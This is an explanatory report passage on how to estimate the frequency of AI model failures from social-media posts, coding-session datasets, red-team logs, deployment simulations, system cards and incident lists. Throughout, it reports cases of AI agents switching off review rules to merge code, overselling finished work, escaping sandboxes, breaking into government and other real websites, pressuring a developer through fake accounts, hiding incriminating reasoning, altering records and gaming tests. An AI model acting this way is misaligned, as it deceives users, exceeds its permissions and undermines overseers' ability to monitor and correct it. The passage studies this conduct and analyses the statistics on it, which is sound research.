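The researchers tested the scoring on 52 posts. Two experts scored each post, and their agreement was 0.70 on weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 against the experts' consensus, the best result of nine models. That is respectable, though choosing the best of nine on the same 52 posts probably inflates its score a little. A bigger problem is that the researchers picked the posts to include examples of each behaviour, so the test shows whether the model ranks posts roughly as experts do, but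 not how often it would raise a false alarm in a large pile of mostly irrelevant posts.

Even a random sample of 52 would have been far too small for that. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate was below 0.2% would have required about 1,500 irrelevant posts without one false alarm. It would take less work to have experts read a random hundred of the 895 reports and count how many are genuine. Standard formulas can then correct the total for the classifier's errors.

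The estimated growth in incidents is more reliable than the estimated number. In the first month, incidents made up 0.21% of the screened posts, so a constant false-positive rate could hardly have been higher than that. At that rate, about 112 of the final month's 53,449 screened posts would be false positives, leaving more than 200 of the 319 reported incidents. A constant error rate therefore can't explain the rise, and removing the false positives would make the growth steeper. But the error rate may have changed if screenshots of agents making honest mistakes became more common, because the model would have had more chances to misclassify incompetence as disobedience.

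The total also depends on the threshold. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a minimum of 6 would have left 182. If two careful readers' scores differed by one point on average, their totals could therefore differ by a factor of almost four.

Undercounting is probably a larger problem than overcounting. People who use AI at work often can't publish their transcripts, many users have no account on X, and people can't report a deception they don't notice. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think scheming-related behaviour is almost certainly more common than their data suggest.

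### Whole sessions, with a denominator

The dataset *SWE-chat* (2026) contains almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from more than 700 code repositories, and it doesn't rely on anyone reporting a failure. The developers had opted into a tool that publishes their sessions on GitHub, including the user's prompts, the agent's replies and the commands it ran. These developers are early adopters who don't mind strangers reading their work, so they may not be typical, but the dataset includes good sessions as well as bad ones.

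In August 2026, researchers published rates for two kinds of failure in 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and their own internal use of coding agents. "Overselling" meant telling the user that work was more complete or better tested than the evidence supported. "Monitor evasion" meant weakening or bypassing a check on the agent's work without permission. They called a case severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code into live use.

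Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions using detailed written rules. The researchers refined these rules on 100 randomly chosen sessions and had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue against each severe finding. They then read the cases where the two models disagreed. The judge had to mark a case as not severe unless the transcript contained strong evidence that it was severe.

Severe monitor evasion appeared in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. Since one session can contain both behaviours, between 1.9% and 3.7% of sessions had at least one. In one case, the question tool returned sixteen blank answers, and the agent listed specific decisions the user had supposedly made. In another, an agent switched off the rule that required someone to review its code, merged the code, and switched the rule back on.

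These rates are much more informative than a count of screenshots, but one user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion. Without that person the rate would be nearer 1%, unless the same person also supplied a large share of all the sessions. The usual margin of error for a rate of 1.9% in 8,600 sessions is about 0.3 percentage points, but that calculation wrongly treats the sessions as independent. False alarms also matter, though less than on X. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of clean sessions, those errors would account for about half of the 1.9%.

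The denominator is also debatable, because many sessions contained no review or test that the agent could have evaded. If only a quarter of sessions did, the rate among those would be 7.6%. The 1.9% figure is better for estimating how often agents cause this trouble in everyday work, while the higher one is better for deciding whether to trust an agent with a review process.

Even so, the rate gives some idea of how few incidents reach social media. At one million coding sessions a month, an arbitrary round number, 1.9% would mean 19,000 severe cases of monitor evasion, about 60 times the 319 incidents of all kinds found on X in the busiest month. The comparison is loose because the definitions differ, but only a very large correction would close the gap.

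### When the user objects

A much broader definition gives a much higher rate. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions. Of these, 5,785 came from SWE-chat, so their data probably overlap with the 8,600 sessions. They counted any breakdown that the developer objected to or corrected in the conversation, from a misunderstood request to a false claim of success.

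A language model first extracted 29,896 such episodes, but a second pass kept only 16,118, or 53.9%. The discarded cases included some in which the model had flagged the agent's conduct as bad although the developer had not complained. Two experts then checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine. Without the second pass, the count would have relied on a single unverified classifier and been nearly twice as high.

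Breakdowns also tended to recur within a project. After a session with a breakdown, the next session had a 51.9% chance of containing another, compared with 33.6% after a clean session. If the overall share of sessions with a breakdown was steady, these figures imply that it was about 41%. That is about twenty times the rate of severe monitor evasion, but the two rates are compatible because about 90% of the episodes led only to extra effort or lost trust for the developer.

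Small differences in definition matter even within the same data. Tang and colleagues found about 5 episodes per 100 user messages for agents that run in a terminal, and most of those sessions came from SWE-chat. But they cite an earlier analysis of SWE-chat in which users pushed back in 41% of turns. One long argument can be a single episode but many turns, and a user may push back simply because they changed their mind.

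Counting objections leaves out errors that the developer missed or fixed without comment, so an agent that got better at hiding its errors would score better. The judges in the 8,600-session study could compare the agent's claims with the output of its commands, but they too could miss errors that left no trace in the transcript.

Tang and colleagues found that breakdowns per user message declined from February 2025 to April 2026, while incidents on X rose almost fivefold during the last part of that period. Both trends are possible if people used agents far more, or if failures that attract attention became more common while ordinary mistakes became rarer. Violated instructions and false progress reports grew as a share of all breakdowns, which gives some support to the second explanation. But part of the decline in breakdowns may come from a change in the tools people used. Terminal agents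 became a larger part of the data, and they have fewer than half as many breakdowns per message as agents built into a code editor.

### Traces on a wiki

AI agents sometimes leave public records themselves. In September 2026, Reuters reported that a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki earlier that year and used it to cheat in tests and for other unintended behaviour. According to CTech's *OpenAI admits its AI agents used a wiki as a springboard*, OpenAI officials had known for weeks without disclosing it. After the Reuters report, the company acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as improvised message boards and said that it needed to expand its disclosure practices.

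This evidence existed without any user complaint, and outsiders could read it without access to OpenAI's logs. Such traces are therefore valuable for proving that a behaviour occurs, especially when a company has not announced it, but estimating its frequency from them is much harder. An analyst could count the posts, the agents that wrote them or the test runs they came from, or treat the whole affair as one incident. Each choice would need a different denominator that only OpenAI could supply. Nobody knows how many other obscure websites contain similar posts that remain unrecognised as the work of an AI.

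## Do red-team logs predict how often failures occur in ordinary use?

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses. Unlike a collection of screenshots, a red-team log shows how many attempts were made, because testers record unsuccessful attempts as well as successful ones. But its failure rate is for attacks, and most people who use a chatbot aren't attacking it. Developers can get closer to an ordinary failure rate by replaying a random sample of real conversations through a new model. OpenAI has compared forecasts made this way with what happened after release. The forecasts were right about most of the large changes, but overall they did no better than assuming that nothing would change.

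### Successes per attempt

A red-team success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts. It depends on how skilled and persistent the testers are, and on which weaknesses they choose to probe. To turn it into a rate for ordinary use, an analyst would need two more numbers:

failure rate = (share of attacks × success rate of attacks) + (share of other use × failure rate in other use)

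Suppose red-team testers succeed in 20% of their attempts. Attacks would then cause 2 failures per 100,000 real conversations if one conversation in 10,000 is an equally skilful attack, and 20 if one in 1,000 is. The red-team log gives the 20% success rate but not how common such attacks are. It also doesn't show how often people get a bad answer without trying to trick the model.

Some tests score a whole series of attempts instead of each attempt separately. In one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model, the attacker gets several attempts and the model passes only if it withstands them all. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the model would fail a test of 100 attempts 63% of the time. Repeated attempts can succeed even if the attacker never changes the question. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*,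 Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Its most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each, 74% of the questions produced at least one harmful answer.

The choice of attacks can also make newer models look better by comparison. For another test of Astra, OpenAI used prompts that attacking models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. Those earlier models did worse than Astra. OpenAI says this is to be expected and warns that the earlier models' scores don't represent their performance on real traffic.

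OpenAI also publishes results on "challenging prompts", real conversations selected because earlier models handled them badly. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model broke the harassment policy on about 18% of these prompts. In representative conversations, OpenAI estimated that it did so in 0.056% of its replies. The first rate is more than 300 times the second.

A constant ratio would make the difficult prompts easy to correct, but the ratio varies widely. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), give both rates for GPT-5.4:

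| Category | Failures on difficult prompts | Failures in real use, per 100,000 turns | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | 280 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 180 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 350 |
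| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 |

Ranking the categories by results on the difficult prompts would put graphic violence well above sexual content, although sexual content was eight times as common in real use. The two categories with no failures on difficult prompts both had failures in production.

### Extrapolating to rarer failures

Tests before release may also miss the worst failures, because a developer might try a thousand prompts on a model that will go on to answer billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to forecast these failures from near misses.

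A prompt that gets a safe answer today might get a harmful one on the next try. Jones and colleagues measure the probability *p* that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour, which can be tiny but is rarely zero. They convert it to a score,

score = −ln(−ln *p*)

which rises as *p* does. Then they take the ten highest scores in the test set and fit a straight line:

ln(share of prompts above a score) = *a* × score + *b*

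Extending the line gives the score that one prompt in 100,000 should exceed, even if the test contained only 1,000 prompts. Suppose one prompt in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁸ chance of causing the failure, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has halved with a tenfold increase in prompts. If the line stays straight, the exponent will halve with each further tenfold increase, so one prompt in 10,000 will have at least a 1% chance and one in 100,000 at least a 10% chance. A few prompts would then be expected to cause frequent failures after release, even if no failures were observed in the test.

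The straight line is an assumption about the tail, the rare prompts with the highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record events such as floods, gives a reason to expect a straight line in many cases but doesn't guarantee it.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasting method on requests, written by a language model, for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of the behaviour for any prompt in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast fell within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some errors must have been much larger than that. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The new method also forecast the share of prompts that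 would cause the behaviour routinely, which is closer to a base rate, and its average error there was roughly six- or sevenfold.

Measuring *p* properly means sampling many answers, so in most of these tests the team instead calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, the method's predictions of whether any prompt would exceed a 50% chance of failure were correct 75% of the time. The deployments in the study had at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the test sets, and both drew their prompts from the same source. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but they had no data at that scale.

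Later tests have given mixed results. Angell and colleagues reduced the computation needed for sampling by steering a model towards harmful answers and then correcting mathematically for the steering. The resulting probabilities for 30% of 7,725 reworded questions accurately predicted the worst case in the other 70%. This was an easy test, since the second set was little more than twice the size of the first and probably contained other wordings of the same questions. The team also found that harmless rewording could change a question's failure probability by several orders of magnitude, so even a precise measurement for one wording is a poor guide to the failure rate for another user's version.

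Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real prompts that a public dataset had marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models.

They trace such errors to the tail assumption. If the probabilities rise faster than the line, the forecast will be too low, and if they level off, it will be too high. The test set may also lack the most dangerous kind of prompt. In one of their experiments, such prompts made up 0.32% of the total. A random test set of 44 prompts would miss them 87% of the time, but 891 deployment prompts would include at least one 94% of the time. When the test set misses them, no line fitted to its 44 scores can account for them. Schwarzer and Niekum retrain the model so that its tail follows the line, which improved the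 forecasts but doesn't help with a model already in use.

Other methods overestimate failure rates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) examines a method that extrapolates from a model's internal activity and finds that its overestimates are largest for the rarest events. A developer therefore can't add a safety margin in the same direction for every method.

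Extrapolation also does not fix the original selection problem. Even a perfect forecast from a red-team log would apply only to future attacks by similar testers. Estimating how often failures occur in ordinary use requires testing that starts from ordinary conversations.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI forecast how often an unreleased model will fail in ordinary use with a method they call deployment simulation. They pick a user's message at random from recent conversations with the current model and remove everything after it. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades the reply for each kind of failure, and the share of replies that fail is the forecast. After the release, the same grader scores the new model's replies to real users.

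The study covered 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories, 11 of which were unsafe content, such as harassment or encouraging unhealthy emotional dependence. The others mostly concerned deception, such as inventing the results of a web search or claiming to have finished a task.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts before the release and replaced them six weeks later, after improving the simulation. The team had not yet looked at the outcomes, so the revised forecasts were blind, but they were not strictly made before the release.

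The most favourable result concerns the direction of large changes. In 13 cases that allowed a comparison with the difficult prompts, the rate of a failure changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

Simulation was right and the difficult prompts wrong in five cases, and the reverse never happened. But three of the five concern extremism, where the difficult prompts had produced no failures for any model and so couldn't show a change. Simulation still looks better, though by less than the headline result suggests. Without extremism, it was right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven. Across all 27 comparisons, including small changes, simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

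### Against the assumption of no change

Predicting a failure rate is harder than predicting whether it will rise or fall. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the correlation between forecasts and outcomes was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 7 or 15 per 100,000.

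The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some failures are always much more common than others. GPT-5.4 presented invented facts as true in 322 of every 100,000 turns and broke the extremism policy in fewer than 5. A forecaster who knew only which failures were more common would achieve a high correlation. GPT-5.4's published rates have a log-scale correlation of about 0.88 with the simulation's forecasts and about 0.87 with the old rates for GPT-5.2.

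Williams and colleagues tested the same comparison formally by checking which forecasts made the observed counts more probable. Simulation did better than the assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average. The p-value was 0.66, so the test gave no evidence of an advantage. Simulation also did better than rates estimated from the difficult prompts in six of nine categories, but those rates were a weak baseline because the team had to convert each category's scores into rates using a line through only three earlier models.

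Simulation beat the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Accurate predictions are most useful for categories whose rates change, but a developer doesn't know before the release which categories those will be.

It is fairer to judge its practical value on the categories where the forecasts predicted a sizable change. In eight categories, the GPT-5.4 forecast differed from GPT-5.2's actual rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and the rate then moved in the predicted direction in five of them. It is probably better to interpret the forecasts by comparing two simulations with each other, as the team did when testing direction, because this removes any bias that affects both.

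The prediction was furthest off for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. Simulation predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns. By the grader's count it rose to 35.2, about three times the old rate and 21 times the predicted one.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Any difference from the original rates had to come from the simulation, because the model and the conversations were the same. Differences introduced by the simulation accounted for most of the largest errors, including calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The changing mix of conversations mattered less, though failure rates often varied more from week to week under one model than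 between successive models.

This suggests better engineering could fix much of the error. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median discrepancy of 1.2-fold when an improved simulation replayed GPT-5.5's conversations through GPT-5.5. That figure measures how realistic the simulation is, not how well it forecasts a new model. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecast for GPT-5.5 because the method had since changed too much.

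The forecast rate of harassment fell from 56 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.5 to 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the next release. But when OpenAI simulated both models with the new method, it found no significant difference in harassment. Most of the apparent sixfold improvement must therefore come from the change in method, and a reader who compared the two system cards would wrongly conclude that harassment had fallen sharply.

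OpenAI says its experiments couldn't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Finding no cases of such a behaviour in a sample would still set an upper limit on its rate, but for a catastrophic failure that limit could be far too high to be reassuring.

### Models that recognise tests

Using real conversations has another advantage, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would with a real user. If it behaves better, the test will underestimate how often it fails.

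Williams and colleagues had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 label conversations as real use or tests. It labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and at least 98.9% of the conversations in each group of conventional tests. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Some of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people who were informally testing the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

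A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment. These appeared in 26.8% of tests for scheming, 0.018% of real conversations, and 0.007% of simulated conversations.

The difficult prompts are poor predictors of how often failures occur in ordinary use because someone selected them for being difficult. Test recognition can't explain this, since these prompts also come from real conversations. Test recognition is a more serious concern for tests with invented scenarios, which include many tests of whether an agent will deceive or sabotage its users.

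Agents are also harder to simulate, because each step may depend on files, websites and other software that have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used another model to imitate those systems' responses, drawing on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When the imitating model had access to the original session and the code as it stood at the time, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. Without that access, the figure was 11.6%.

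OpenAI later simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and found about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol. The realism test gives some reason to trust that comparison, but a simulation can look realistic without correctly predicting what a new agent will do.

### Old public chats as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to have their conversations published. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of these chats through five newer OpenAI models and compared the failure rates with those in production.

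The predictions were typically off by a factor of about three, and 95% were within a factor of about eleven (1.04 orders of magnitude). If the prediction was 10 failures per 100,000 turns, the true rate would usually be between 1 and 110. That is precise enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but not to show whether a new model is slightly safer than the last. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

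It is surprising that the method works at all, because the chats are years old and come from volunteers who knew that strangers might read them. It works partly because the new model writes a fresh reply, so its failures depend on its own tendencies rather than the old models' answers. Calculator hacking appeared in the WildChat replay of GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, although the model in the original chats could not have introduced it.

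The old chats supply only the mix of situations. The overall failure rate is an average over situations:

failure rate = sum of (share of conversations in a situation × the model's failure rate in that situation)

If people in WildChat ask for relationship advice three times as often as today's users, failures that arise only in such conversations will look three times as common as they are. That error would be tolerable when failure rates span four orders of magnitude. But a set of difficult prompts can overrepresent the situations that cause a failure by a factor of hundreds, and the factor can differ for each failure.

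WildChat predicts poorly when the old chats lack a situation, because that situation's share is then zero and reweighting cannot recover it. About two-thirds of the sampled chats had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. For six categories that Sheahan and Carroll link to agent-like work, such as lying about tools or misreporting what the model had completed, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. A few extreme misses probably produced most of that difference, since 95% of all predictions were within a factor of eleven.

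### Errors that forecasts and outcomes share

In both studies, the same kind of grader scored the forecast and the outcome. This makes the comparison consistent, but the comparison can't reveal mistakes the grader makes equally often on both sides. Suppose a model deceives users in 100 of every 100,000 turns and the grader detects 40 of them. A perfect simulation would forecast 40 and the production check would find 40, so the forecast would look right despite missing 60% of the deception.

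As with the posts on X, false alarms matter most for rare failures. Wrongly flagging one harmless reply in 10,000 would add about 10 false alarms per 100,000 turns, roughly as many as the failures the study found in several categories.

OpenAI found one such error when GPT-5.5 seemed to do worse than its predecessor on difficult prompts about hate. The grader had been penalising it for translating hateful text, although the policy allows this. OpenAI also suspected that removing personal details from conversations was causing false alarms for fabricated facts, the most common failure in the GPT-5.4 data.

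Errors can also vary between models. The grader relies on a model's written reasoning to detect several kinds of deception, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. If later models conceal more, the forecast and the measured outcome could both fall while deception stays the same. Outside researchers usually can't see the reasoning. In Sheahan and Carroll's test, hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but this error was measured against the grader's own production figures rather than the true rates.

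The main study also left out much of OpenAI's traffic. It excluded business accounts, the Codex coding agent and the API, through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their products. It also excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People may well use temporary chats or opt out of data use for their most sensitive conversations.

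The forecast and the outcome both omit this traffic, so their agreement doesn't show how much it matters. If 10% of conversations were excluded and they failed ten times as often as the rest, the overall failure rate would be 1.9 times the measured one. The gap could be much larger for failures that require access to files or other software. For instance, if an agent deleted a customer's database through the API, the deletion would appear in neither the forecast nor the production check.

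## What can be learned from model cards and company disclosures?

A system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model, may include failure rates in production, scores on tests the developer designed, and accounts of individual failures. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish incident pages and risk reports between releases. These disclosures are probably the most detailed public record of AI failure, but the developers decide what goes into them.

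### Test rates, rates in use and anecdotes

The GPT-5.5 card's 18% figure for harassment comes from a test on difficult prompts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a more alarming test rate. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

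Nine in 43 is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate on this test could plausibly be between 11% and 35%. The rate also depends on what counts as a failure. Anthropic examined one of the nine runs in depth and treated the other eight separately. If only that run met a stricter definition, the rate would be 1 in 43, or about 2%. Neither figure estimates how often the model fails for ordinary customers, who would rarely ask it to break into a network with its safeguards off.

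The GPT-5.5 card's figure of 0.056% for harassment in representative conversations is the failure rate per reply in actual use. If replies failed independently, a conversation with ten of them would have about a 0.56% chance of containing a failure. The true figure is probably lower, because someone who gets one abusive reply has often requested it and will get several in the same conversation. OpenAI has also reported about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts from tens of millions of internal coding runs, but deliberate tests caused many of those alerts.

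Anthropic's figures on break-ins by its models show how much an estimated failure rate depends on the denominator. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models got into real outside systems during security tests that should have been offline. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, and the fourth turned up in August in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those without finding another case as serious.

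| Transcripts counted | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 141,000 in the first search | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| 9.2 million with signs of internet access | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| 481 million in the wider search | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

The last rate is about 2,600 times lower than the first, although the number of incidents barely changed. In most of the 481 million transcripts the model probably had no internet connection, so they are weak evidence of what it would do with one. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The best denominator for estimating how often Claude breaks into real systems when it can reach them would be the number of those tests that were accidentally online.

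The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is mildly reassuring because a search that caught only half of such incidents would have had a 6% chance of finding all four. But Anthropic already knew what those four looked like, and a different kind of break-in might be harder to spot.

An anecdote can show how a failure happens, which a percentage can't, but it has no denominator and so can't give a failure rate. In an account quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, OpenAI describes telling an internal model to post its results only to Slack, the workplace chat service. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the environment meant to contain it, and posted the results publicly on GitHub. OpenAI said its existing evaluations had not captured this kind of behaviour.

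A long report can still omit the denominator needed to calculate a failure rate. In August 2026, OpenAI published 37 pages on its agents' misconduct, including the attack on Hugging Face. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026) notes that the company did not say how many agents took part.

### Comparing one card with the next

A published rate can change because the developer changed how it measures, as happened with harassment between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A better grader can make a safer model look worse. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of every 100,000 conversations and the grader catches 40% of them, so the model card lists a rate of 40 per 100,000. The next model misbehaves in 75, but a new grader catches 80%, so the listed rate rises by 50% to 60 per 100,000 even though misbehaviour fell by a quarter.

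*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an agent that bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The automated grader did not consistently flag this. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading and extended its monitoring to all traffic from evaluations and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Both changes should increase the number of cases the company finds, even if its models behave as before. On 6 October, a grader itself misbehaved by trying to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found in an evaluation.

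Keeping the test and the grader fixed doesn't fully solve the problem, because models may differ in how they respond to being tested. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the British tests, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the reason. Training may have improved the models, or they may only have recognised the test.

Verbal ratings are even harder to compare. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The commentary adds that Anthropic retroactively worsened a rating for known chemical and biological weapons after it discovered an eleven-month gap in a classifier. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also updates the company's thresholds for automated AI research and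 the development of novel weapons. The same word may therefore describe different levels of risk in two reports, and none of these words corresponds to a number of failures per use.

### METR's list of 44 incidents

METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, has collected 44 cases in which an agent took steps that clearly went against its user's intention (*Documented AI Agent Incidents*). *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter post about METR's findings, describes one agent that had accidentally seen the correct answer to its task and deliberately widened its confidence interval so that the result wouldn't look "implausibly tight".

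| Source of the incident | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| METR's own tests | 18 |
| A blog post by OpenAI | 3 |
| Companies that reported anonymously | 2 |

The number of public incidents from each company is not a reliable measure of how often its agents misbehave. In the list METR compiled for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, seven times as many incidents from public documents come from Anthropic as from OpenAI. None come from Google or Meta, although both companies took part in the assessment.

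METR had an AI agent search public documents and included every individual incident described in enough detail, so a developer gets onto the list by writing up its failures. Of the 21 incidents from Anthropic, 13 come from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, 7 from the one for Opus 4.7 and 1 from the one for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview may have behaved worse, or Anthropic may have looked harder for failures and written up more of them.

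Disclosure bias is a form of selection bias in which the developer's willingness to publish determines what outsiders can count. It can easily reverse a ranking of developers by number of failures. Suppose developer A has 1,000 serious failures, notices half of them and publishes 4% of those it notices. Developer B has 10,000, notices a tenth of them and publishes 0.2% of those it notices. A list of published incidents will contain 20 from A and 2 from B, so A will look ten times worse even though B has ten times as many failures. If customers or regulators treated such a list as a ranking of behaviour, A would also learn to publish less.

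The list can't be converted into a rate either. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and kept the 18 that seemed most interesting after a quick review. METR believes most of the 24 public incidents happened during real use, but they come from different models with different amounts of use, so no single denominator fits all 44 entries. METR also left out tests designed to provoke misaligned behaviour, so the list isn't a summary of red-teaming results.

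METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case on the list, because none of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. But an agent that did erase the evidence would be much less likely to appear on the list. METR also warns that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents. According to Insurance Journal, OpenAI reported in August that some models tried to conceal misconduct by deleting or altering records.

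### Nineteen cases from OpenAI

OpenAI's disclosures page shows that a count of published cases is a poor guide to when incidents happened. The page began with six reports in mid-September 2026 and had 19 a month later, but most of the incidents dated from May or June. All four cases that OpenAI added in the week of 16 October happened in June, and Forlini reports that the company learned of three of them only in August or September.

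Delays like these make the most recent months look safest. A chart of the 19 cases by date would show a peak in early summer and a fall afterwards. The fall might be real, since OpenAI says it has blocked models from the live internet during training and testing. But the chart would look much the same if the company had not yet found or published the later incidents.

The delays are unusually well documented for the breach of an Australian government website. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Documents tabled in parliament and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that OpenAI's security team had logged the incident by 12 August, 54 days after the breach, following a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".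 The company took another 29 days to tell the agency responsible, in an email to an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours later, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The prime minister criticised OpenAI for the delay (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

Dividing the 19 cases by the billions of runs in that review gives a publication rate of less than one in 100 million, not a failure rate, because OpenAI chose which cases to describe. Agents had also made more than 15,000 edits to the German wiki mentioned earlier, but OpenAI did not disclose this at first. It explained that the episode was "similar to the ones we'd shared", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Leaving out similar cases makes sense if the purpose is to warn people about each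 new kind of failure, but it makes the list useless for measuring frequency, because a failure that happened a hundred times could appear only once.

OpenAI said in September that the industry "does not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment, according to CTech. Without one, each company decides how serious a case must be to report, whether to group related cases and how long it can wait before reporting them. Outsiders can sometimes show that a company's disclosures are incomplete. Before the disclosures page existed, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had reached twelve more websites than the company had described. Some of the evidence came from a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University, which showed that agents had requested one news page tens of thousands of times. IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports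 that both companies have had to add to their first accounts.

### What the companies hold back

Outside reviewers occasionally see material that the public doesn't. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

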